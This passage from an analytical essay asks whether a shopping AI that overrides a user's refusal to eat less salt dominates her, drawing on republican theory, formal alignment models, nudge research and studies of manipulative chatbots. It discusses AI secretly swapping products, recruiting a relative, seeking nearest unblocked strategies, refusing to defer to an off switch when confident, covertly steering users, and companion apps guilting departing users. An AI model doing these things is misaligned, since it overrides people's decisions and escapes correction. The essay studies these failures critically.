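A law that limits the salt in tinned soup is different, even if it changes Ruth's diet by the same amount. Under Pettit's "tough-luck test" for public decisions, people who dislike a law should be able to regard it as bad luck, rather than the work of a will that is hostile or indifferent to them, because they share equally in controlling the lawmakers. Ruth might grumble about the salt law and still accept it as bad luck, but she could hardly see it that way when her own AI changed her soup after she told it not to.

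### Can software dominate anyone?

According to Hamilton, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms cannot dominate people because they have no wills. They think automating some government decisions could even reduce domination by giving officials less discretion. But they accept that a bank's loan algorithm might merely transmit its creators' will, and that customers must therefore be able to challenge its decisions.

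Pettit counts even a small household robot that puts the furniture in order every evening as an agent, because it represents its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a purpose. To dominate someone, an agent must also know what a choice is, identify the options in it, and be able to interfere or not as it wishes. The robot can't do this. Ruth's AI can clearly identify her options and change them, though people will disagree about whether it wishes anything.

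If it doesn't, the company may still dominate her through it. Pettit describes officials who apply a law reluctantly because refusing would put their jobs at risk. They don't dominate anyone, but the state they serve may. An AI that carries out a company's policy on salt is in much the same position.

The case is harder when an AI finds its own way around Ruth's refusal, against the company's wishes as well as hers. If the AI has no will, then under Pettit's theory nobody dominates her, and the event would have to count as something like the flood at the soup factory. That seems wrong, because the AI, unlike a flood, will keep adapting to what she does. Capasso, in *Manipulation as digital invasion*, leaves open whether technological systems have intentions. She focuses on whether people can check an influence and respond to it, and Ruth needs that ability whether or not the AI has intentions.

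### What the AI owes Ruth after a refusal

Ruth controls the AI's power over her groceries only if three things are true after she refuses. She must be able to find out what the AI has changed, since she can't correct a change she doesn't know about. She must be able to reverse the change easily, because otherwise the AI has replaced her option with a harder one. And the reversal must last until she says otherwise, because if the AI can undo it the following week, she has her soup only as long as the AI allows it.

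Capasso offers a similar test for digital nudges. A nudge becomes a dominating "invasion" if it does not track the person's interests, distorts options that matter to her, exposes her to misrepresentation she doesn't control, or leaves her no way to check and counter it. Capasso stresses that transparency is not enough, because people may know that a company is influencing them and still have no way to contest it.

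The table applies the three requirements to a Ruth who has refused to eat less salt.

| Response | Can she find out? | Can she reverse it at little cost? | Will the reversal last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFER | Yes, if the dish has a label | Yes, by ignoring the dish | Yes, if the AI drops the dish when told |
| DEFAULT | Yes, by reading the order | Yes | Not if the basket resets every week |
| SUBSTITUTION | Only by reading the tin and guessing the reason | Not before she finds out | Nothing ensures it |
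| REMOVAL | Yes | Only if the AI gives way | Only while the AI is willing |
| RECRUITMENT | Only if her son or the AI tells her | No | No |
| FORBEARANCE | There is no change to find | There is no change to reverse | It depends on what the AI could do next |

DEFAULT passes the first two requirements and fails the third, which is why it can seem harmless in any one week. RECRUITMENT's failure can't be repaired by any setting, because even though the AI can restore a shopping list, it can't make Ruth's son forget what it told him about her diet.

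FORBEARANCE covers two different arrangements. In one, Ruth's "no" becomes a setting that prevents the AI from changing her order for her health until she turns the setting off. In the other, the AI reconsiders every Thursday whether to change her order, and so far it has always decided not to. Ruth gets the same soup either way, but she controls only the first arrangement. Which arrangement a real assistant provides depends partly on how firmly its code enforces a refusal.

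Even a very well-behaved AI may need such a setting. Pettit thinks that virtuous rulers, who would treat people well even when it was inconvenient, would still dominate their subjects, because virtuous people can become corrupt or have moments of weakness. His objection would not apply to rulers who were incapable of acting badly, but he calls that idea fantastical. It is less fantastical for software, since a developer can withhold the permission to edit an order. But the developer can restore that permission in the next update, so Ruth's security would depend on what restrains the company.

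Power that an AI never uses can still change how people behave. Hamilton describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that targeted advertisements will reveal his plan to his partner. Ruth might likewise start paying cash for crisps so that the AI doesn't see them, even though it hasn't changed her order.

### Power or probability

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the claim that unused power makes people unfree. They think a person's freedom depends on how likely it is that someone will actually prevent them from acting. On their view, as Moen describes it, you are free to do something as long as no one prevents you. On this view, any prevention is also a loss of freedom, even prevention that the person controls, so the man with the locked cabinet would be unfree to eat his candy until he got the key back.

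The theories disagree about two hypothetical assistants. The first has unlimited power over Ruth's order but is so reluctant to use it that it has only a one in 10,000 chance of interfering each week. The second can't override her settings, but each week there is a one in 100 chance that an accidental fault brings back the low-salt list. If the weeks are independent, Ruth's chance of getting the wrong soup at least once in a year is about 0.5 per cent with the first assistant and about 41 per cent with the second. Carter and Kramer would say that the first leaves her freer. On Pettit's account, only the first dominates her, because nobody wills the fault in the second.

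Most people who just wanted their soup would choose the first assistant, which counts in favour of Carter and Kramer. But a year of good behaviour wouldn't establish the figure of one in 10,000, and an update could change the AI's inclinations without any visible sign. So even someone who cares only about probabilities has a reason to want a lock that works. Carter argues that the two theories make no practical difference to judgements about how free people are.

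Goldwater argues instead that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. That is plausible for Ruth if she pays cash because the AI has lectured her about crisps before, but less plausible if she has only read that such assistants can change orders.

Another objection is that Pettit's theory finds domination almost everywhere. Ruth's son has a key to her flat and could swap the tins, and so could a neighbour who waters her plants. Pettit replies that domination comes in degrees, which depend partly on how easily and safely someone could interfere and on whether the power is lasting or a passing opportunity. He asks only that people have enough protection in their basic liberties to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. By these measures the neighbour hardly dominates Ruth, because a neighbour would have to carry tins up the stairs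 and might get caught. The AI dominates her more, because it can easily and safely change the order every week while she is asleep.

Simpson takes the objection further, arguing that a public strong enough to keep a government in check would also seem strong enough to dominate any individual. Pettit answers that people could gather the general support they need only for complaints against the government, not for ganging up on one person. Even if he is right about the public, his answer does not apply to a company that controls an AI by itself.

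The theory's more serious limitation for Ruth's case is that it applies to a standing relationship, not a single act. An AI that she can't control can still honestly offer her a well-labelled dish, and there is nothing wrong with that offer. An AI that she does control might ignore her "no" one Thursday and preselect low-salt soup. If she notices and restores her order with one tap, and it stays restored, the AI has disobeyed her but hardly dominates her. If it preselects the soup every Thursday, she has good reason to doubt that she controls it.

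## Formal models of an AI that has been refused

An AI that preselects low-salt soup every Thursday, however often Ruth takes it out, may be working as its developer specified. Suppose the developer scores it on how little salt its customers eat. The AI is then an optimiser, which means it takes whichever available action has the highest expected score. Ruth's "no" will change what the AI does only if it alters those scores or rules out some of the actions.

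### Designing somebody else's environment

In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang, Chen and Parkes (2009) study how an "interested party" can change an agent's behaviour by making limited changes to the agent's environment, "without directly mandating particular behaviors". For example, a website might move its buttons so that users upload more, or a teacher might hand out gold stars.

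If the interested party knows what the other person wants, it can work out a change that would produce the behaviour it hopes for. Usually it doesn't know, so it picks a guess about her preferences that fits everything she has done so far, makes the change that would work if the guess were right, and watches what she does. If she does something else, it rules out that guess and tries another. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the number of possible preferences is finite, this procedure gets as close as the party likes to the best result it could achieve, in a limited number of rounds.

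Ruth's AI might start with three guesses about why she buys salty soup: it is cheaper, it comes first on the page, or she likes the taste. The AI discounts the low-salt soup, then moves it to the top of the page, but she ignores the discount and scrolls past the soup. The AI uses her refusal as another observation to help choose its next attempt. The procedure ends when the AI succeeds or when no remaining guess gives it any chance of doing better.

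The framework can accommodate a refusal. The list of admissible changes always includes making no change, and a designer could make that the only option once someone has said no. The goal could also depend on the person's preferences, although Zhang and colleagues set that version aside for most of the paper. They also assume that the person doesn't think ahead about future changes. If Ruth realised that the AI was using each purchase to learn what to change next, she would have a reason to hide her shopping from it.

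The later paper *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* extends the method so that it can redesign an environment for any interested party's objective, such as Ruth's health or a supermarket's profit.

### Forbidding one route at a time

Suppose the AI gains 10 points if Ruth eats less salt, and it takes her "no" to mean only that it should stop asking. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

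| Response | Chance that Ruth eats less salt | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| SUBSTITUTION | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| DEFAULT | 0.7 | 7 |
| REMOVAL | 0.6 | 6 |
| RECRUITMENT | 0.5 | 5 |
| OFFER | 0.3 | 3 |
| FORBEARANCE | 0 | 0 |

The AI chooses SUBSTITUTION because a secret swap works more often than a dish that Ruth can turn down. It has no preference for secrecy itself. If the developer forbids secret swaps, the AI moves to DEFAULT. If the developer forbids that too, it stops ordering salty food, and if that is also forbidden, it writes to her son. It chooses OFFER only after the developer has forbidden all four.

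Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a website about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), describes this pattern. In its main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy and discover that it plans to give them heroin. They add a penalty for heroin, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every listed drug, and it looks for an unlisted one. Later it plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay people to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign. RECRUITMENT is the same sort of move, because a rule about what the AI may do to Ruth's groceries doesn't cover what her son says at lunch.

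According to Arbital, the problem should recur when an AI is searching for whatever serves its goal, has too many similar options for anyone to list, and lacks a complete account of what people value. In noughts and crosses, a programmer could forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square amounted to the same move. In a kitchen, the AI has far more options. It could plan smaller portions of soup, let the salty brand run out more often, or fill Ruth's calendar with lunches at a restaurant that cooks without salt.

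A commenter on the article objects that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something subject to a list of ad hoc penalties, because the design would fail for many other reasons. The reply is that advanced systems will probably search for the best option in some form, whatever their designers call it. The objection has some force for a household AI built on a language model, which may not be maximising a salt score. Observing such systems is a better way to find out how they behave after a refusal.

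### Treating the refusal as evidence

A more careful AI would treat Ruth's "no" as evidence about what she wants. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.5 probability that she objects only to the taste, in which case eating less salt is still worth +10. Otherwise she objects to eating less salt or to being steered, and reducing her salt is worth −10. SUBSTITUTION still works 95 per cent of the time, so its expected value is 0.95 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10) = 0. Ruth accepts OFFER with probability 0.6 if she objects only to the taste, and never otherwise, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3, and the AI now chooses it.

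The AI's apparent respect for her refusal depends on the 0.5. If the AI becomes 90 per cent confident that taste was the only problem, SUBSTITUTION is worth 0.95 × (9 − 1) = 7.6 and OFFER is worth 5.4, so the AI goes back to swapping her soup in secret. With these numbers, it switches at about 73 per cent confidence. Ruth has said nothing new, and the AI may have become more confident just by reading other customers' complaints about bland food.

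A developer could increase the penalty for being wrong. At 90 per cent confidence, raising it from 10 to about 33 makes OFFER the better option again. But at 99 per cent confidence the penalty would have to be about 365, and no fixed penalty is large enough for every level of confidence short of certainty. In this calculation, as for the doctor in Groll's example, a refusal is only one factor to be weighed, so enough evidence on the other side can always outweigh it.

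### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot aims to do what is good for her, but it doesn't know whether the action it is considering would be good or bad for her. It can act without consulting her, tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

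If the human always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, because she allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

In Ruth's kitchen, acting at once corresponds to SUBSTITUTION, switching off corresponds to FORBEARANCE, and waiting corresponds to asking, "Shall I swap your soup for a low-salt one?" If she answers correctly and asking has no drawback, the question is worth 4.75 when the AI is 50 per cent confident that taste was her only objection, and 8.55 when it is 90 per cent confident. Both figures are higher than those for SUBSTITUTION and OFFER, so even a confident AI would ask, if it trusted her answer. But if Ruth has already asked the AI to stop steering her, the question has a drawback that this calculation leaves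 out.

The result changes if the AI expects her to make mistakes. Suppose it thinks she would say no 20 per cent of the time even when the swap would suit her. At 90 per cent confidence, asking is then worth 6.84 and a secret swap 7.6. The AI tolerates fewer mistakes as its confidence rises. At 90 per cent confidence, it prefers asking only if it expects her to refuse wrongly less than about 11 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, the limit is about 1 per cent.

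Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain what a person wants will defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. They consider the robot's refusal to defer sometimes appropriate. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the goal of driving safely to school is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. That is reasonable for a toddler, but an AI that is confident in its estimate can't easily distinguish a competent adult who disagrees with it from someone making a mistake. The model represents how reliably a person chooses what is good for her, but doesn't separately represent her right to decide.

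The game also differs from Ruth's case in that a robot the human has switched off stays off, whereas Ruth's AI is still running, with access to her grocery order, after she has said no. Suppose it began 90 per cent sure that less salt would be good for her, all things considered. It expects people to refuse 90 per cent of the time when the change would be bad for them and 30 per cent of the time when it would be good. By Bayes' rule, her refusal lowers its confidence to 75 per cent. With the earlier numbers, SUBSTITUTION is then worth 4.75 and OFFER 4.5, so the AI swaps the soup even after taking her refusal into account.

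Two later papers examine how much uncertainty such a robot needs. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too sure of what an irrational person wants has less reason to let her switch it off, but one that is too unsure keeps asking and is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the person communicate a preference first, from which the robot estimates what she values. If she is only boundedly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain, though an uncertain robot might still disable the switch. The paper leaves repeated interactions, like those in Ruth's kitchen, for later work. An AI that learns from 50 grocery orders a year will normally become more certain about her and, by this reasoning, less inclined to defer.

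### A short list of permitted actions

Arbital suggests giving an AI a list of actions that people have approved instead of a list of forbidden ones. *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), an early machine ethics program, had only two actions to choose from. It was a prototype adviser for one kind of dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses a treatment that would benefit him. The program could either accept the refusal or try again to change his mind.

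MedEthEx could not circumvent a patient's refusal because its list of options didn't include hiding a drug in his food, asking his daughter to press him, or making the treatment the default on an admission form. It could still give bad advice by recommending another attempt at persuasion when the patient had heard enough, but the decision would remain his.

The same list left out accommodation. A program that can only accept a refusal or try again would never suggest surgery without transfusion, as was done at Johns Hopkins, however well it weighed the patient's autonomy against his health. Adding "change the patient's care so that he no longer needs what he refused" to the list makes the program much more useful, but the designer then has to specify which changes count as accommodation.

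A more elaborate weighing of principles wouldn't fill this gap. *METHAD*, a later medical ethics adviser, represents a case as a network of factors. Its autonomy node takes a weighted sum of influences, such as whether the patient has the capacity to decide, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. This can represent a complicated case better than a simple rule, but it still treats autonomy as a quantity, and it can't recommend an action it wasn't given.

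### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave the AI's full range of actions available but change what it gets credit for. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate action could easily do harm there. Their examples include a person's political beliefs. They train the AI to ignore any benefit it could gain through changes to the delicate part.

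In the simplest example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gets it there late, for a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push her into the river. An ordinary optimiser pushes her and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the reward as if she would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing her then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If she falls into the river for some other reason, the agent may take the short path, because it can still respond to changes that it had no incentive to cause.

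In Ruth's case, the method depends heavily on what the designer protects. An obvious choice is to protect her tastes and her beliefs about salt, so that the AI gains nothing by changing them. The AI can still get its 9.5 points through SUBSTITUTION, which lowers her salt intake through the soup without changing her attitude. Protection designed to prevent manipulation of people's preferences would therefore not prevent this form of circumvention.

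The designer could instead protect the groceries, calculating the effect on Ruth's salt intake as if the basket still held her usual goods. The AI would then get no reward for SUBSTITUTION or for preselecting low-salt items. But it can still gain by getting Ruth to choose differently, so it would have a reason to frighten her about her heart or write to her son. If the designer protects her mind, groceries and family together, the AI can get very little reward except from tasks unrelated to salt. This is close to FORBEARANCE, but it also removes any health reason for the AI to look for a dish she would like.

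An intermediate version would give credit only when Ruth knowingly chooses a labeled dish. This fits the difference between OFFER and SUBSTITUTION quite well. The designer would have to draw the causal paths finely enough to separate an informed choice from tapping "approve" because she is tired, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding how to divide up a real situation is hard. They also say that deciding what is delicate is an ethical question. Ruth has partly answered that question by refusing, which shows at least one thing she doesn't want the AI to use or bring about.

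Removing an incentive doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated article recommender whose users gradually come to like whatever they see. The method slowed this drift without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, but it didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only where accidental effects are unlikely to be bad. It doesn't settle the case of the cheaper own-brand soup, where Ruth's salt intake falls as a side effect.

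### When the AI can change what Ruth wants

All these calculations assume that Ruth's preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to decide whether to follow her earlier instruction or her new one. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy when she no longer worries.

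The model adds the person's "cognitive state" (preferences, beliefs and emotions) to the usual description of actions and results, so the same action can be good by the standards of one state and bad by those of another. Suppose that showing Bob conspiracy theories is worth −100 to him now, but makes him value each later showing at +100. For an AI that adds up his evaluations at each moment, the total is −100 after the first showing, 0 after the second and +100 after the third. The AI therefore makes him a conspiracy theorist, although he would have refused at the start.

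Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation should count. The right-hand column of the table applies each to Ruth.

| What the AI tries to maximise | What it could mean for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Her evaluation at each moment | A few unpleasant months are worthwhile if she ends up loving low-salt food |
| Her evaluation at the end | Almost any method will do if it leaves her pleased |
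| Her evaluation at the start | The AI holds her to the refusal even after she withdraws it |
| The evaluations she would have had without the AI | The AI ignores anything she has learned from it |
| Her evaluation at each moment, as long as the AI doesn't alter how her preferences develop | The AI can't offer a dish that might change her taste |
| Her evaluation of the next step only | The AI won't plan a long campaign, but may still use a trick that pays off at once |
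| The evaluation of one "correct" version of her | Somebody has to decide which Ruth is the correct one |
| An outcome that every possible version of her finds at least as good as no AI action | One version that objects can veto a change |

Carroll and colleagues find that all eight either risk influence that people wouldn't want or are too cautious to be practical. The last is their own proposal, and it does rather well on Ruth's numbers when applied to the two readings of her refusal instead of to two stages of her life. SUBSTITUTION is worth 9.5 if she minds only the taste and −9.5 if she doesn't, so it fails. OFFER is worth 6 on the first reading and 0 on the second, so it passes, and it beats doing nothing. The AI's confidence in either reading makes no difference, so the 73 per cent threshold is no longer a problem. But if Ruth hates being steered and an unwanted suggestion makes her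 even one point worse off, OFFER fails too, and the AI can only leave her alone.

Their definition of influence is also too narrow for refusals. It says that an AI influences someone if her cognitive state develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. After a successful SUBSTITUTION, Ruth still likes salt, still refuses to cut down and still believes that she is eating her usual soup. Her state hasn't changed, so by this definition the AI has not influenced her. The model could count the swap against the AI if her reward function gave swapping a low value, but an AI that learned her values only from her satisfaction at dinner would never discover that she valued it so little.

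"Stop steering me" is even harder to represent. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly represent a person's wishes about how an AI may change her. They suggest letting a person's reward function evaluate the change from one set of preferences to another. They also show that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that seems sinister in one story and welcome in another, so we may not be able to tell which it is from the numbers alone.

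### Counting a change to the surroundings

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) includes changes to a person's surroundings in its definition of interaction. In its model, what a person can do and be depends on her resources, her own characteristics and the society she lives in. An AI interacts with her whenever it changes any of these, whether or not she uses the AI or knows it exists. Ruth's AI therefore interacts with her when it edits a basket she never opens.

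London and Heidari set two conditions that an interaction must meet to be permissible. It must leave the person able to live above a basic minimum, and for each of the best lives open to her, judged by her own considered values, it must leave her one at least as good. These conditions are designed for serious matters. If soup plays only a small part in Ruth's idea of a good life, SUBSTITUTION may satisfy both, but that doesn't make it permissible, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

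Their account of paternalism is more useful here. In their example, two friends are talking on a subway platform when one of them, distracted, steps onto a train going the wrong way, and the other drags him off. London and Heidari think this is justified because the friend who intervenes knows what the other would choose, the distracted friend is unaware of a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and being dragged off a train is a small burden compared with the mistake. If any of these conditions fails, the interference is unjustified.

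SUBSTITUTION fails because the AI has plenty of time to tell Ruth about salt. If she already knows, it also fails because she isn't acting in ignorance. The AI's confidence that she would benefit can't make up for either failure, whereas in the expected-value calculation enough confidence could make up for anything. London and Heidari don't intend software to apply their criteria automatically, and they expect ethical and technical difficulties if anyone tries. One difficulty for Ruth's AI would be recognising that she understands the facts about salt and still wants the soup, without treating her continued refusal as proof that she doesn't understand them.

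## Experiments on steering people

In the formal models, the AI knew how well each response would work. DEFAULT, for example, had a 0.7 chance of getting Ruth to eat less salt, but that number was made up. Experiments on nudging give a rough idea of how large such effects are. They also test whether it helps people to know about a nudge, and whether they mind being nudged.

### How far a nudge moves people

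Researchers often report the effect of a nudge as d, the difference between the average results with and without it, divided by the standard deviation. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined 447 effects and found an average d of 0.43. If results follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 means that the average person who gets the nudge scores higher than about two-thirds of those who don't.

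Mertens and colleagues also found moderate publication bias, meaning journals were more likely to publish studies in which the nudge worked. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, consider the bias severe. They combined several statistical models of how results go missing, giving most weight to the models that best predicted the data. This adjustment lowered the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0 to 0.14. On this analysis, the data are about equally likely whether or not nudges have an average effect, so they don't prove that nudges fail.

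The breakdown by type matters more for Ruth. For nudges that only give information, the average fell from 0.25 to zero, with strong evidence against any average effect. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence is inconclusive. For nudges about food, it fell from 0.66 to 0.02, or to 0.27 when counting only the most precise estimate from each study.

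Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also interpreted the data much less favourably than Mertens and colleagues did. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, used the Mertens meta-analysis as a typical example of what is wrong with meta-analysis.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to both the high average and the low ones. The corrected averages come from models in which the true effects of different nudges vary widely, and which assume that this variation is symmetrical. Since 91 per cent of the observed effects are positive, the models imply many unpublished negative ones. Those may exist, but the data would look the same if most nudges did almost nothing and a few worked well. A method without the symmetry assumption puts the average of the positive effects at 0.37, with a wide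 interval from 0.14 to 0.60. Because this average covers only nudges that moved people in the intended direction, a developer can't use it to predict whether a new nudge will work.

In one of the strongest results in the data, cafeteria customers ate more on days when they were served larger portions. The reported d of 3.08 is misleading because everyone who finished the dish got the same maximum score, which made the standard deviation unusually small. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8, which is still large. Ruth's AI could probably reduce her salt intake by planning smaller helpings of her usual soup, without changing any products.

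Newer work has pooled the results of earlier meta-analyses. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a 2025 synthesis by Hu and colleagues of fourteen meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies. The average effect was 0.27, but it fell to almost exactly zero after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Such corrections can lower an estimate too much. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, a working paper whose abstract appeared in New Economics Papers (2025), covers nudges and other ways of changing behaviour. After adjusting for publication bias, it finds a mean effect of 0.063, with strong evidence that the effect isn't zero.

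Government trials avoid part of this problem when officials keep a record of every result. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, nudges by two government units changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in studies published in academic journals. So in the government trials, about one more person in 70 did what the nudge encouraged. Ruth's AI can try again every week, so even a small effect on each choice can add up.

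There is also some evidence about making things harder, as in REMOVAL, where Ruth is left to buy her own soup. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an effect of 0.67 for added inconvenience and 0.58 for defaults. The estimate for inconvenience is based on only five observations, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.19.

### Telling people about the default

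Bovens suspected that nudges work best when people don't know about them. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* by combining results from 23 publications, which covered nearly 16,000 participants. In each, researchers compared a nudge with the same nudge plus a message disclosing it. Disclosure in this literature can mean telling people that the nudge exists, what it is for, how it works or who is behind it.

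The disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than the hidden ones, by 0.12 on a scale much like d. Two corrections for small-study effects remove this advantage, while another raises it to 0.40. In studies that also included a group with no nudge, disclosed and hidden nudges had about the same effect. Some of the disclosures asked participants to help the researchers, so people may have gone along as a favour.

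About 88 per cent of the effects come from defaults, so this evidence is fairly relevant to DEFAULT. But most of the studies took place online, with little at stake. The only two field experiments, both about food, found practically no difference between disclosed and hidden nudges.

Defenders of nudging can argue from this result that people who know about a default and still keep it may agree with it, and that a government can be open about a default without making its policy less effective. Critics can take it as showing that disclosure doesn't protect anyone, because people who know about a default are no better at resisting it.

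Suppose 60 out of 100 shoppers keep a hidden low-salt default, and 60 out of another 100 keep it when it has a label. All 60 may be happy to eat less salt, or 30 may be happy while the other 30 would prefer their usual goods but are in a hurry, skip the label or take the default as expert advice. Counting only who kept the default doesn't distinguish these cases. The label could also put some people off while persuading others, leaving the total unchanged.

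*Emotion Beyond Bias* supports the first reading. It found that how easily people can be nudged doesn't seem to depend on disclosure, but does depend on whether they already wanted the option. So agreement may well explain why many people keep a disclosed default. It doesn't explain Ruth's case well, because she has said she doesn't want the option. If a labelled default still reduces her salt intake, she may have changed her mind, but it is at least as likely that she has stopped reading the labels.

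A better experiment would first ask people whether they wanted low-salt goods and then give the labelled default only to those who said no. Later, the researchers would restore each person's old list and apply Bovens's test of whether the change disappears with the nudge. A lasting change would still be hard to interpret, because habits can outlast whatever produced them. For example, after households stop receiving reports on their energy use, the effect on their consumption fades by only 10 to 20 per cent a year.

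### Approving of nudges in general

Bruns and colleagues note that a solid majority of Europeans and Americans support nudges, and that people prefer open nudges to covert ones. Some defenders of nudging in medicine use this kind of public support as an argument for it.

In an experiment on health choices, doctors and patients had significantly different ethical attitudes to clinical nudging, and people judged nudges differently depending on the point of view they took. The researchers were concerned that doctors may underestimate how much nudging can harm informed consent and patients' trust. If so, a doctor who sincerely tries to nudge only in acceptable ways could still nudge patients in ways they would object to.

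The developer of a household AI is in a position similar to the doctor's. If a team finds a low-salt default harmless, they are judging it as people who set defaults and won't have to remove the soup from the basket every Thursday. Surveys don't solve this problem for Ruth either, because someone can approve of a restaurant serving salad with its burgers and still be annoyed if the waiter brings salad after she has asked for fries.

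### An assistant with a hidden aim

A developer might instead ask users whether they are satisfied with the assistant. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to distrust their answers. The researchers randomly assigned 233 people to talk to one of three AI agents about hypothetical decisions. Some chose among products, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem such as a conflict. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after the conversation.

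A neutral agent tried to benefit the user. A second agent had a hidden aim and instructions to influence the user covertly. A third had the same kind of aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

| Result | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
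| Found the agent helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the agent helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The paper is inconsistent about two of these figures. Its abstract gives 35.8 per cent for the neutral agent in financial decisions and 62.3 per cent for the agent with a hidden aim, but the gap is large with either pair.

The extra tactics made little difference to how many people switched. So an assistant with a hidden aim and instructions to pursue it could steer people effectively without being taught any psychology. Most people found the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13 per cent of those who met the second agent and 29 per cent of those who met the third volunteered that they had noticed signs of an ulterior motive. The researchers hadn't asked about this directly, so others may have been suspicious without saying so.

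The trial doesn't show how often real assistants behave this way, because the researchers told the agents to manipulate people. Nobody lost any money, and people may be more careful when their own is at risk. Participants had stated their preferences in the first round of ratings, but they hadn't told the agent to leave those preferences alone. The agents could only talk to participants and couldn't change a basket or write to a relative.

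### Saying goodbye to a companion app

A person who says goodbye to a chatbot has declined to continue, which is closer to a refusal. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond to goodbyes. These apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or sources of emotional support, and most earn more when people stay longer.

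De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of real conversations for about 60 common farewell expressions. Farewells appeared in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5 per cent of those with Flourish, a wellness app, and 11.8 per cent of those with an AI companion in an earlier experiment. They were more common in longer conversations, so an app will often get a clear signal that one of its most engaged users is about to leave.

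The researchers next audited 1,200 farewells, 200 for each of six popular apps. The users were simulated, although the abstract calls the farewells real. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the user's side of four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list. The replies came from the commercial apps. Two authors judged whether each reply was manipulative and agreed almost every time.

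The headline figure of 37 per cent (374 manipulative replies out of 1,000) covers only five of the six apps. The rates were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 per cent for Talkie, 31 per cent for Replika, 26.5 per cent for Character.ai and 13.5 per cent for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies out of 200, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31 per cent.

De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish as evidence that such replies aren't inevitable, which seems right. Flourish focuses on mental health and was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time, but six apps are too few to show which of these explains the difference. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, so some of the clinging replies may come from how those characters were written. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether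 the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something else.

They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in experiments. The shares in the table add up to more than 100 per cent, apparently because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
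|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressing the user to answer a question | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Acting as if the user can't leave without permission | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

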